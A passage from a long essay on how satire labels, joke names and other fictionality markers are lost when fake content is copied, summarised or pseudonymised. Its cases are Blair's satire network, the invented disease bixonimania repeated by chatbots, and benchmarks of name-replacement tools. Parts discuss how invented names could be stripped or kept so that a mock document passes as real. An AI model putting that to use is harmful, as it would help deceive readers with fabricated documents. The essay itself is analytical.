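The deceiver can also use their own address, telephone number or bank account. This leaves a trail that investigators might follow, and an address at an unfamiliar domain may put off a careful reader. But a fraudulent invoice has to list an account the deceiver controls for them to get paid, so replacing the reserved account number is no extra work.

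## Satire copied without its label

In *‘Nothing on this page is real’*, Saslow (2018) reports that Christopher Blair, a liberal blogger in Maine, launched America's Last Line of Defense with other bloggers during the 2016 US presidential campaign. It is a network of Facebook pages and websites filled with news that Blair invents to trick conservatives into sharing it. He labels the pages as fiction and puts absurd names in the stories. Other people have copied the stories for years, so what happens to the labels can be compared with what happens to the names.

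Blair calls his stories satire, though some fact-checkers dispute that. He wants some readers to miss the markers, whereas a teacher or an army that makes a mock document wants nobody outside the exercise to be fooled.

### Labels on the site, jokes in the text

The network has used about 40 web domains. NewsGuard's *America's Last Line of Defense Network*, a reliability rating, lists the labels on them. A banner above each story reads "Information You Probably Shouldn't Trust", a notice on the About page states that everything on the site is fiction, and a tag such as "Satire" or "Death Hoax" follows the author's name. Blair told NewsGuard that his sites have more disclosures than *The Onion*.

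The names in the stories are often jokes. In June 2018 Blair posted that police had arrested a New Hampshire congressman, Arnim Zola, for defacing Donald Trump's limousine. The fact-checking site Snopes pointed out that Arnim Zola is a villain in Marvel comics. Both of New Hampshire's representatives at the time were women.

In a story from May 2019, sixteen judges find enough evidence to indict Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton for "Conspiracy to Create a False Conspiracy", and Trump's "Director of Information and Propaganda", Art Tubolls, welcomes the news. Snopes' *Did Judges Agree AG Barr Has ‘Enough to Indict Clinton and Obama’?* (2019) explains that neither the crime nor the office exists. "Art Tubolls" is an anagram of Blair's nickname, Busta Troll. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that the name recurs across the stories, along with the names of two of Blair's late friends, Joe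 Barron and Sandy Batt.

Blair also used an impossible date in a 2018 meme, where he claimed that Hillary Clinton had founded an anti-Trump website on 29 February 2017. Snopes gave the date as one of two main signs that the claim was false. The other was that Blair had obtained the web address himself a few days earlier.

### What the copies lost and kept

BuzzFeed News' *How A Liberal Troll Became Spammers' Favorite Fake News Source* found copies of Blair's 11 most popular hoaxes from two weeks in early 2017 on 48 websites. At least 22 of these sites had owners in Macedonia, Georgia or Kosovo. Within a few hours, 19 or more sites had copied a story about an FBI warrant for Obama's arrest, including its closing picture of a guinea pig with an American flag. Another site copied, word for word, a story in which Busta Troll goes to prison for, among other things, exposing conservative websites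 run by Macedonian teenagers. The article doesn't report whether the copies kept Blair's labels.

Snopes found a verbatim copy of the story about the sixteen judges on the blog FightForAmerica.live, without Blair's disclaimer. The copy still contained the invented crime, the invented office and Art Tubolls. Outside the text, the only hint that the story was satire was the name "Satire World" in a copyright notice at the bottom of the page.

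Fact-checkers quoted both the original and a copy of another story, in which Senator Cory Booker's fictional son Elroy attacks a street-corner Santa Claus. Snopes' *Was Cory Booker's Son Charged with Assault After Attack on Santa?* (2019) quotes the version published on 24 December on one of Blair's sites, along with the site's notice that its content was fiction. By the next day the story was on AJUAnews.com, a site that tried to get visitors to download software they didn't need. *Hoax news site invents attack on Santa by non-existent Cory Booker son* (Greenberg, 2020) quotes passages from this copy, and they match the original, including the phrase "kindly old elf".

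Greenberg refuted the copy mainly through its names. Booker has no son. In the copy, a police officer named Satya Martin comments on the attack, which supposedly happened in Hope, New Jersey. That township has fewer than 2,000 residents and no officer by that name. AJUAnews had also used the name in another false story, for the spokeswoman of a nonexistent group of Democrats. An invented name can therefore show that a story is false and, if it recurs, connect that story to other fakes.

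For *How a disinformation network exploited satire*, Funke (2020) checked each of the first 30 or so stories on AJUAnews and found that almost all came directly from Blair's network. He writes that such sites often remove the disclaimers. He also traced at least 104 sites to what looked like a single operator. One copied story, about a huge Trump rally in Chicago, drew nearly 200,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook, compared with about 14,000 for Blair's original.

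The figures don't show that the missing label caused this difference. People often shared AJUAnews stories in large pro-Trump groups, which would have increased their reach anyway. NewsGuard notes that no disclaimer appears beside the headline when someone shares one of Blair's own stories on social media. A person scrolling through Facebook would therefore have seen an unlabelled headline whether the story came from AJUAnews or from Blair.

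People still copy satire without its label. On 18 May 2026, Blair's network posted on Facebook about a body double for Joe Biden. The next day, an account on X announced as breaking news that the double, "AJ Barron", had agreed to testify. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced the story to the Facebook group, whose description and banner both disclosed that the content was invented, but these disclosures didn't help readers on X. Malashenko searched for the double's name in news reports, on government websites and in an archive of Trump's posts, and found no such person. She would have had less to search for if the post hadn't named the double. Blair also uses the surname often, in memory of his friend.

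Distinctive wording can help, just as a name can. In April 2026 Blair invented a quarrel between Trump's press secretary and a CNN reporter. Duke searched for an insult from the story and found only copies of Blair's post, whereas a real quarrel in the White House press room would have produced news reports.

Nobody seems to have counted how many copies kept the names. Lead Stories (2018) reported that copying sites often left out the disclaimer "and any other hints" that the stories were fake, so some copiers edited the text. Names probably survive copying less often than the known cases suggest, because a fact-checker can easily connect a copy to Blair if the name Art Tubolls is still in it, but may never make the connection if someone has replaced it with a real official's name.

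### Why copying separates them

The website adds the banner, About page and footer automatically. Someone who copies a story takes the headline, the text and perhaps the picture, and pastes them into another site with its own banner and About page, so the label is lost without anyone deleting it. A name in the text stays until someone changes it.

The copiers had little reason to change any of the names. They earned money from clicks, and Blair told BuzzFeed News that they would copy and paste as many stories a day as they could. The names survived because nobody tried to remove them, though many would have been easy to remove. Arnim Zola is a surface marker, which a copier could have replaced with an ordinary name in seconds. Elroy Booker is harder to fix because the senator has no son, so changing the first name would still leave a nonexistent person in the story.

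Copiers who did change the wording sometimes left traces. In 2017 Blair sent a takedown notice to the company hosting a site called Conservative Stamp. Schenk (2017), in *Christopher Blair Sends DMCA Takedown To Fake News Website Conservative Stamp*, reports that the site removed a few of his articles but kept using others in slightly reworded form. In one new headline, a kneeling NFL player pressed assault charges against a "Disabled Veterinarian", though the accused man in the article had lost body parts to a rocket in Fallujah. The original headline presumably had "vet" or "veteran". The rocket, like the deadline in the Ostrell Vale release, only made sense with the original word.

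Rewording also damaged real names. *A fake news site stole my story* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) describes an altered copy of the reporter's own genuine article, in which *Vanity Fair* had become "Vanity Truthful" and the alt-right had become "the alt-proper". The copy was probably made by software that swaps words for synonyms without regard to meaning. A current language model would be unlikely to make such mistakes, so these cases are a poor guide to what remains after a second model pass.

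If the author used a real person's name, a copied story also lacks an invented name that could show it is fiction. In October 2017 Blair's network published a story that accused Sergeant La David Johnson, an American soldier killed in Niger, of desertion. Poynter (2017) reports that other sites quickly republished it. Snopes' *Fake News Purveyors Apologize for 'Satire' Story Calling Fallen Soldier a Deserter* (2017) describes how its staff refuted the story with a statement from the Department of Defense. Looking up the soldier's name would only have confirmed that he existed and had died. Blair apologised and agreed with critics that he should have used a fake name and photo.

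### Readers who believed it anyway

In June 2023 Blair published a story in which the crowd boos the country singer Garth Brooks off the stage at the "123rd Annual Texas Country Jamboree" in Hambriston, Texas. Neither the festival nor the town exists. The story also has a mayor of Nashville called Art Tubolls, according to Taste of Country's *Phony Garth Brooks Article Fools Texas Governor Greg Abbott*. The governor of Texas shared Blair's story on Twitter with the comment "Good job, Texas", then deleted the post.

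Abbott was better placed than most people to notice that the town didn't exist. He also shared a link to the original on the *Dunning-Kruger Times*, a site named after the tendency of people with little expertise to overestimate their knowledge. He could have seen both the label and the invented names, much as the people who copied Hilda Whitcher's number from the card in their wallets could have seen the word "specimen" on it.

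Sid Miller, then the Texas agriculture commissioner, shared another of Blair's stories about Brooks, in which the singer plays to a half-empty arena in Illinois. After PolitiFact contacted his team, he added a line to his post explaining that the story was satirical. A missing label is easy to restore if someone tells the person who shared the story.

Many people who share a story never open it. A Macedonian who ran a pro-Trump site told BuzzFeed News that one of his articles had about 2,000 likes and 1,000 shares but only 500 visitors. This is one man's count for one article, but it suggests that few of the people who share a story may see a marker in its fifth paragraph. The name Arnim Zola was in the first sentence of a short Facebook post, so everyone who read the post could have noticed it. The headline about Cory Booker's son is false but doesn't seem odd, so only readers who know about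 the senator's family would catch the error.

Blair has given two incompatible accounts of his readers. He told BuzzFeed News in March 2017 that he gave them "invented names they won't bother to Google". Two months later, in *If you're fooled by fake news, this man probably wrote it* (Gillin, 2017), he said that the average person searches Google, finds nothing, looks at the About page and understands. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Gillin he knew of no research to support that kind of claim. The first account fits the evidence better, at least for the people who shared the stories.

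Professional editors can miss satire too. In September 2012 the Iranian news agency Fars published as fact an *Onion* story about a fictional Gallup poll, in which most rural white Americans said they would rather vote for Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, than for Obama. The editor missed the joke but evidently read the story carefully enough to see a political problem, because the agency cut a description of Ahmadinejad as a man who had repeatedly denied the Holocaust. The Irish Times' *Onion leaves Iranian agency scarlet* reports this as the only change, while The World (2016) cites a report of two changes.

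HuffPost UK's *'American Voters Prefer Ahmadinejad To Obama'* shows that the Fars version still included Dale Swiderski, a West Virginia resident who likes Ahmadinejad better. His name is invented but ordinary, so a failed search for him would prove little. Gallup's name was more useful because Gallup is real and could tell VOA that it had never conducted such a poll. Fars apologised and said it had taken the story down in less than two hours.

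### When readers see the label

Labels can work well on readers who see them. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen ran two studies comparing humour labels on inaccurate Facebook posts with warnings from fact-checkers and from other users. Participants were more likely to regard a post as false if it had a humour label than if fact-checkers had flagged it, according to Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019). The humour labels also made people less willing to share the posts.

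The fact-checkers' warnings did little good in those studies, but that may not hold more generally. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that such warnings significantly reduce belief and sharing, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. This doesn't weaken the result for humour labels. They did better, possibly because they explain what the author was doing and don't accuse anyone of lying, so a reader can accept them without taking sides.

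Sometimes only a label can show readers that a claim is satire. *Too many people think satirical news is real*, from Ohio State University, gives the example of a claim that John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, called an attack on two Saudi oil tankers "an attack on all Americans". The claim comes from *The Onion*, but Bolton might well have said it, and it contains no invented name or office that a reader could look up.

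Getting a satire label to readers is difficult. Facebook tested a "[Satire]" tag in 2014, but it appeared only on the related headlines shown after someone clicked on an *Onion* article. Posts on people's timelines, including those on *The Onion*'s own page, had no tag, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook to Onion readers* (2014). People who saw only a friend's post therefore didn't see the tag.

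Blair has since tried putting the label inside the content. The picture with his April 2026 story about the CNN reporter has the words "NOTHING on this page is REAL" in its lower right corner. This is an improvement on a banner because anyone who copies the whole picture also copies the label. But a crop can remove the corner, and someone who pastes only the text leaves the label behind. "This story is invented" would also be better wording, because "this page" becomes ambiguous when the picture is copied to someone else's page.

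## Bixonimania: fictional papers repeated by chatbots

The websites that copied Christopher Blair's satire took whole stories, jokes included. Chatbots answering questions and researchers citing papers usually take only a claim from a document. In 2024 a Swedish team published papers about an invented eye disease. The disease appeared in chatbots' answers and in a medical journal without the papers' many jokes.

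Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the internet gets into the answers of large language models. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. They published two blog posts on Medium in March 2024 and then two papers on a preprint server, which publishes research before peer review (Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*). The journal *Nature* made the experiment public in April 2026.

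### The jokes in the preprints

Osmanovic Thunström meant the name "bixonimania" to warn doctors, because nobody in medicine would call an eye condition a "mania", according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026). The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, doesn't exist. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that Google Translate turns his name into "the Lying Loser". His employer, Asteria Horizon University, and the town it is in, Nova City, California, are also invented (Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*).

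The April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that supposedly recognises the disease in photographs. It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The results section reports 92% accuracy and calls this "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". Five other passages use "made up" or "fictional", including one in the conclusions and one in the list of references.

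The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in which people sat in front of a blue lamp for four weeks. Its title includes the phrase "r-BS design", and its methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". The paper also sorts them into Fitzpatrick skin types such as Q and Z, although the real types are numbered I to VI. No sentence states that the whole paper is made up.

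The server accepted the papers despite these markers. Its record shows that it received the April preprint (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) on 15 April and approved it ten days later. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of filter between a joke paper and a chatbot's answer and was surprised not to find one.

### Which answers came after the preprints?

Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* gives the usual account, that several major chatbots began describing bixonimania as real within weeks of the two fake studies. On this account, the chatbots had access to papers full of jokes and repeated their contents as fact.

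One of the best-known chatbot answers about bixonimania may predate the first preprint. According to To Vima, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" on 13 April 2024. The server received the first preprint on 15 April and put it online on 26 April. If the newspaper has the date right, Copilot can't have dropped the preprint's fictionality markers, because the preprint wasn't available yet.

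The blog posts were already online. The title of one, dated 16 March, was a question about how many people suffer from bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American list many jokes from the preprints and none from the posts, so the posts may have had no marker apart from the name of the disease. Copilot might not have needed the posts, since some of the reported answers came from asking a chatbot about bixonimania by name, and a model could produce a phrase like "relatively rare condition" from the question alone.

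Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT also answered questions about bixonimania in April 2024. Gemini attributed the condition to too much blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The reports don't give the exact dates of these answers. An answer from that month could reflect the April preprint only if it came in the last five days, and it couldn't reflect the May preprint.

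The most promising candidate is an undated answer, reported by Straight Arrow News, in which an AI tool stated that the disease affected one in 90,000 people. The April preprint gives this figure only in its abstract. If the figure came from there, the tool drew on a paper that is openly labelled as made up. But a blog post on the disease's prevalence might well have contained the same figure.

Chatbot answers from 2025 and 2026 could also show markers being lost, since both preprints were online by then. But it is hard to tell what those answers drew on, because the source could have been the blog posts, either preprint, or a journal article that cited one of the preprints.

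Osmanovic Thunström attributes the results mainly to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. This may be right for the later answers. But a few weeks is very little time to train a model on new pages and release it, so a chatbot that was describing the disease by April 2024 had probably found it through a web search.

When she described the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

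The experiment also had no comparison group. If the team had invented a second disease and described it in papers without any jokes, comparing the two would have shown whether the markers had any effect. The experiment can't rule out that chatbots would have repeated the second disease twice as often, which would mean the jokes worked fairly well.

### How a summary loses a marker

The preprints' own abstracts show the loss of fictionality markers more clearly than any chatbot's answer. The body of the April preprint accompanies the 92% accuracy figure with a remark that the entire paper is made up, but the abstract gives the figure without the remark. The "fifty made-up individuals" in the body of the May preprint are called "fifty participants" in its abstract.

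The team may have kept the fictionality markers out of the abstracts on purpose, so that the papers would look credible at first sight. But a summariser without that aim would probably have left them out too, because an abstract gives the finding and the method and has no room for the funders or the owner of the lab. The word "made-up" is in the middle of the methods section, but it is still a surface marker and easy to lose, because the sentence works just as well without it.

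A chatbot's answer is shorter than an abstract, and the user's question determines what it includes. Someone with sore eyelids wants to know the cause and the treatment. The Sideshow Bob Foundation is irrelevant to both, so a competent answer leaves it out even when the model has read the paper correctly. If a search tool gives the model only the abstract, the model never receives that joke.

A summary can also make a false claim more believable by dropping the detail that shows it is wrong. Both preprints define blue light in their abstracts as light of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. (Blue is roughly 450 to 495.) This may be another joke or a plain mistake, but it could have alerted a reader who knows some optics. Summaries routinely leave out ranges in brackets, and shortening "blue light (500-700 nm)" to "blue light" removes the error and leaves a believable cause.

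An author who expects people to summarise a mock document should therefore put the marker in the answer to the question they are most likely to ask. If the preprints had given the light of a second moon as the cause of the disease, a summary would have had to mention the moon or leave out the cause. Such a marker makes the document less realistic, as the Resting Bridges Act did with the mock press release.

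### The article that cited a preprint

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, appeared in the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* in November 2024. It describes 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, a condition doctors call periorbital melanosis (POM). One sentence in the discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and adds that research on the mechanism is under way. The preprints had only called for such research, so the article's claim is slightly firmer.

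The sentence ends with a reference number, which preserves slightly more than a chatbot's answer because a reader would normally find the cited paper's authors and title in the reference list. Someone who reads Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian could still notice that an author's name means "Lying Loser". The table traces each marker from the preprints to their abstracts and then to the sentence in *Cureus*.

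| Marker | Where the preprints have it | In an abstract | In the *Cureus* sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the disease | Throughout | Yes | Yes |
| Author's name | Above the abstract and near the end | No | No, at most in the reference list |
| Invented university | Mainly at the end | No | No |
| Joke funders and thanks | At the end | No | No |
| "Made up" or "fictional" | In the body | No | No |
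| Skin types Q and Z | In the May preprint's results and discussion | Yes | No |
| "Blue light" of 500 to 700 nm | Throughout | Yes | Only as "blue light" |

Only the name of the disease got through both steps unchanged. The disease, like the appointment of a new Keeper of Spans, is the main news, so no summary could leave it out.

Osmanovic Thunström chose the name to alert doctors, but three authors from a dermatology department put it in an article that passed peer review. She suspects that reviewers stopped other papers that cited the preprints. Those cases would never become public, so one published citation can't show how often the name worked.

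Looking the name up wouldn't have helped much. Fact-checkers could refute Blair's stories partly because a search for the people in them found nothing outside those stories. A search for bixonimania in late 2024 would have led to the blog posts and the preprints, which seemed to confirm one another. The April preprint cites a Medium page by a "Bixonimania Research Foundation", although the entry ends with "Fictional Reference". A training exercise that puts several matching documents online could create the same problem, though a single mock letter doesn't.

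It isn't clear how the disease got into the article. Smithsonian magazine takes such citations as a sign that the researchers hadn't read the preprints. They might instead have read only an abstract, or accepted a sentence from a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström sees a general problem with academics relying on AI tools without looking at the sources.

The article gave the disease a new, peer-reviewed source that contained none of the jokes. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made language models treat bixonimania as more real, which is plausible, though she offers no comparison of their answers from before and after the article appeared. The effect on the markers is more certain, because a reader who starts from the article has to follow the reference back to find any of the jokes.

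### Medical form and rare words

Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, who studies how language models handle fabricated medical information, thinks the form of the preprints mattered. To Vima reports him as saying that models are more likely to elaborate on a falsehood when it looks like a medical study than when it looks like a social media post. Qazinform quotes him making a similar point about formal medical writing.

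If this holds for other kinds of document, it is a problem for markers in mock documents generally. An exercise needs a letter or report that looks official, which would also make a model more likely to build on its contents. In a mock paper, a joke in the acknowledgements has to counter the impression of real research created by the abstract, p-values and numbered references.

If Copilot's answer of 13 April drew on anything, it was probably a blog post, which doesn't look like a medical study, so form can't be the whole explanation. The rarity of the word may have mattered more. A false claim about conjunctivitis appears among thousands of sound pages on the same disease, but there were no sound pages on bixonimania because nobody else had ever used the word. An invented name makes it easier for a person who knows the field to recognise a document as fiction, but it may lead a search tool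 straight to that document.

### Retraction and later answers

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and states that the editorial staff no longer trust the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagree with the decision. The notice doesn't claim that the 250 patients were invented, so the study may have been genuine, and one sentence about a fictional disease contributed to its retraction.

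The preprint server withdrew the May preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature*'s article and nearly two years after posting it. On the page, now headed *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the server gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the April preprint. The withdrawn page is clearly labelled, but it no longer shows the skin types or the Sideshow Bob Foundation. Copies saved in 2024 still contain all the jokes, without the label.

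By the time *Nature* published its article, the chatbots' answers had diverged. Straight Arrow News reported that Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe condition. The *Cureus* article also uses the word "emerging", though this may be a coincidence. ChatGPT's answer is the best sign in this case that a model can detect the fiction, because the press hadn't yet exposed it. The model may have detected the jokes or the lack of serious research on the disease.

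Several chatbots have given corrected answers since then. OpenAI told reporters that its current models provide safer and more accurate health information, and Google said that the earlier answers came from older models (Qazinform). Both companies' models have no doubt improved since 2024, but a web search for bixonimania now also finds articles about the hoax. A chatbot can answer correctly about the disease by repeating those articles, without recognising any of the markers, which it could not do for a mock letter that no journalist has written about.

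## Replacing every name: what pseudonymisation tools achieve

Chatbots that described bixonimania left out most of the jokes without being asked to. People use pseudonymisation tools to replace names and other identifiers, for example before a lawyer or doctor sends a client's or patient's document to an AI service. Someone who wants a mock document to pass as real must also replace its invented names, so the miss rates of these tools are the closest measurement of how often automatic find-and-replace would miss one.

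### From a name to its substitute

A pseudonymisation tool has to find every mention of a name, work out which mentions refer to the same person or organisation, give those mentions the same substitute, and repair any grammar that no longer fits.

Matching characters isn't enough to find the right mentions. In *RedactOR*, Singh, Dzialo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who is 76 years old and takes 76 mg of aspirin a day. Replacing every "76" would hide the age but also change the dose. Their system, which Oracle uses on medical records, has a language model return each item with a few neighbouring words, such as "76 years old", to show which "76" is the age. It also groups related mentions, so that if "Dr. Adam Wilson" becomes "Dr. Kevin Chang", a later "Wilson" becomes "Chang".

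Replacing a name in English requires little grammatical repair. Pronouns are harder to change, because replacing "he" with "they" also affects the verb, and the editing program in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) has a separate step for this. In Russian, the name itself changes with its role in the sentence, so Ivan can appear as Ivana, Ivanu, Ivanom or Ivane (*Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration*). *TuGeBiC* (2022), a collection of Turkish-German transcripts, avoids such repairs with substitutes chosen by hand. The last vowel of each substitute place name is of the same kind as the original's, so the Turkish suffixes already in the text still fit.

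Repairing the text around a replaced name can also cause problems. Hou, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs*, warn that swapping a name without adjusting the rest of the text can introduce errors. But in their question-answering test, a model scored 76.6 out of 100 on text with simple swaps and only 66.5 when another model had regenerated the text around the same kind of substitutes.

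### The October 2026 benchmark

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five existing tools and an engine of his own on 1,000 documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English. The documents were computer-generated contracts, certificates, business letters, personnel papers and hospital discharge summaries. Each Russian document contained on average about 30 names, addresses, organisations and identity numbers, and each English one about 26. These details were all invented, though the names looked ordinary, so the tools were in effect removing fictional names from mock documents.

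The best existing tool for each language left at least one whole value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. Beskorovainyi's engine left one in 0.3% and 0.2%. About four in ten documents contained deliberate typing errors, double spaces or odd number formats, which made the task harder. Among the rest, the best existing tools still left a whole value visible in 41% of the Russian documents and 38% of the English ones. If partly hidden values also count, such as an address with the postcode masked but the town visible, the best English tool failed on 83.5% of documents.

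The engine runs on top of the two best existing tools and adds its own rules. Probably the most important rule for names is that once the engine finds a name anywhere in a document, it hides every mention of it. The best English tool sometimes masked a person's full name but missed the same name in the signature, or in a short form with a title.

Beskorovainyi wrote the engine, the test and the program that generated the documents. He improved the engine over six earlier sets of documents from the same program, while the other tools ran on default settings. He published the final set and the scoring rules before the test, so he couldn't pick a favourable result afterwards, but the engine could still be fitted to documents from this one program. On the fourth set, an earlier version of the engine left part of a value visible in 15.5% of the English documents, compared with 0.2% in the final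 test. The benchmark included no real documents.

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested real documents, including 1,268 court judgments. They combined 13 detectors, several of them language models, and replaced whatever any of the 13 flagged. A person's name remained in 47 judgments, or 3.7%. The combination also flagged about one in seven of the words that identified nobody. A hospital or court may accept that to protect people, but a mock press release with so many needless replacements would be unlikely to fool anyone.

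A single language model makes fewer needless changes but misses more. Singh and colleagues tested their system with GPT-4o on 100 clinical notes. About 98% of the items it flagged were correct, and it found 95% of those it should have, but it caught every item in only 79% of the notes. With simpler instructions from earlier studies, the same model caught every item in 36% to 56% of the notes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would presumably do better.

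### Why a small miss rate adds up

Suppose a tool catches each of *n* mentions with probability *r*, and that catching one has no bearing on catching the next. It then catches all of them with probability *r*ⁿ. In the benchmark, the best English tool left no whole value visible in 42% of documents, with about 26 values in each, so

*r* = 0.42^(1/26) ≈ 0.967.

A tool that misses one value in thirty therefore leaves at least one value in place in more than half of such documents. The table shows the chance of a clean document for this *r* and two others. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model-based tool that finds just over 91% of the items it should. Beskorovainyi required 99% for identity numbers.

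| Mentions in the document | *r* = 0.91 | *r* = 0.967 | *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 6 | 57% | 82% | 94% |
| 26 | 9% | 42% | 77% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 37% |

For 99% of documents with 26 values to come out clean, the tool could miss only about one value in 2,600.

The benchmark's figures allow a rough check of the independence assumption. By the strict count, the best English tool fully hid 95.4% of identity numbers and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations. An average document had about 13 items from each of these two groups. If the misses were independent, about 12% of documents would have no misses, but 16.5% had none. The misses must therefore have clustered in some documents, partly because some were longer or had more typing errors.

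The assumption that misses are independent is even less accurate when the same form of a name recurs. A tool that doesn't recognise "OVBC" as the name of a council will probably miss it every time, so the number of different forms matters more than the number of mentions. Suppose a long report names one council 200 times in four forms. If each mention were a separate chance to fail, a tool with *r* = 0.967 would produce a clean report about once in 800 attempts. If the tool either catches or misses all mentions of a given form, the chance is 0.967⁴, or about 87%. But when it does fail, it may leave fifty mentions behind, which a reader is much more likely to notice than one.

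Once the engine finds a name, it hides it everywhere, so repeating a name makes it less likely to survive. A name that occurs three times in the same form survives only if the tool misses all three mentions. If misses were independent, the probability would be 0.033³, or about one in 28,000. In practice it would be higher, since the reason for missing one mention often applies to the others. The rule also works only if the engine can link the mentions to each other, which is harder with initials or a nickname.

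An author can therefore make a name harder to remove by varying its form instead of repeating it. How much this helps depends on the software. *RAT-Bench* (2026), which tests tools on names and addresses at several levels of difficulty, found that conventional name-recognition tools often failed when the text gave a name less explicitly, for example by spelling it out. Tools based on language models often did almost as well on these names as on explicit ones.

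### Traces of replacement

Beskorovainyi's engine replaces names with numbered placeholders such as PERSON_1 rather than with invented names. After a language model has written a summary or a reply, the engine puts the original names back. This last step is similar to inserting a real name into a text written around an invented one.

In English the engine made one error in 760 answers. In Russian about one name in twenty came back in a wrong form, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one such error. Most of these errors were wrong endings, such as the plural Kharitony for Kharitonov. The engine also garbled some first names, turning Timofey into Timofya. A Russian reader would probably notice such a form immediately, but might blame a careless typist or bad translation software and never suspect that the document had once been fictional.

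Inconsistent substitutes are harder to spot. Maier and colleagues' simple rule for grouping mentions didn't connect "Weber" with "Kay Weber", so one person could get two new names. In a collection of company emails, they found that people's substitutes changed from one message to another at a rate of 37.7%. The opposite error, different organisations sharing a substitute, occurred at a rate of 17.3%. Stricter matching would reduce one error and increase the other. An early version of Beskorovainyi's engine gave people with the same surname the same placeholder, which turned a landlord and a tenant into a single party. He considers this worse than a missed name because the user is unlikely to notice it.

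Substitute names can be consistent and still not fit together. In a worked example by Singh and colleagues, a patient from Palo Alto, California, goes to Stanford Medical Center with stomach pain. After replacement, he lives in Mountain View, also in California, but goes to "Harvard Medical Center". Each new name is believable by itself, but a reader may wonder why he would travel to a hospital whose name suggests it is in Massachusetts. Replacing Ostrell Vale, Lower Pell and Mill Road one at a time could produce the same mismatch.

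Small models can also reuse the same replacement names. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) generated substitutes with a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In a trial run, it replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", which it had copied from an example in its instructions. Better examples fixed this, but the model still drew on a small stock of names. A name that recurs in unrelated documents could link them, as "Satya Martin" linked two false stories on AJUAnews.

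In the same experiment, Sadani and Kumar compared replacing sensitive values with plain labels, random fake values and the model's own suggestions. Each method left 24.9% of the sensitive values visible, because all three used the same detector. Better substitutes made the text read more naturally but did not remove anything the detector had missed. They may even make missed values harder to notice. Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage that a missed name blends in among realistic substitutes, and the name of an invented village would blend in just as well among real ones.

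### When the user knows the names

Privacy tools have to recognise names they have never seen, often in thousands of documents. Someone with one mock document can read it, list the invented names and search for each, which removes most of the difficulty that the benchmark measures. The remaining failures come from forms of a name that the person overlooked, such as the initials and the email address among the six mentions of the Ostrell Vale council.

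Replacing words from a list can still change the wrong ones. In 2012 a cheap edition of *War and Peace* for the Nook, Barnes & Noble's e-reader, had the word "Nook" wherever the translation had "kindle". In one sentence a light "had been Nookd" (Language Log's *It was as if a light had been Nookd…*). The publisher most likely replaced "Kindle", the name of Amazon's rival device, with "Nook" throughout when converting its Kindle edition, according to Time's *War and Peace E-book Readers Find a Surprise in Their Nooks*. A reader, Philip Howard, found the mistake (The Drum's *eBook translator garbles War and Peace* (2012)).

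The publisher knew exactly which word to look for and seems to have found every instance, but the search failed because the brand name was also an ordinary verb. A mock document could exploit this with an invented name made of common words, such as a village called Reading Lately. But an editor can avoid most of the damage by searching for the whole name with its capital letters, and a language model can usually tell when the words are being used as a name.

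Off-the-shelf privacy tools would also leave many fictionality markers in place, because they detect only certain kinds of information. The best Russian tool in the benchmark has no category for organisations, so it would presumably keep the name of an invented council. It left a value visible in 608 documents, and 410 of those contained an organisation it had missed. Maier and colleagues chose to keep dates, so their system would leave 31 June unchanged. A law requiring bridges to rest would also remain, because it isn't personal information.

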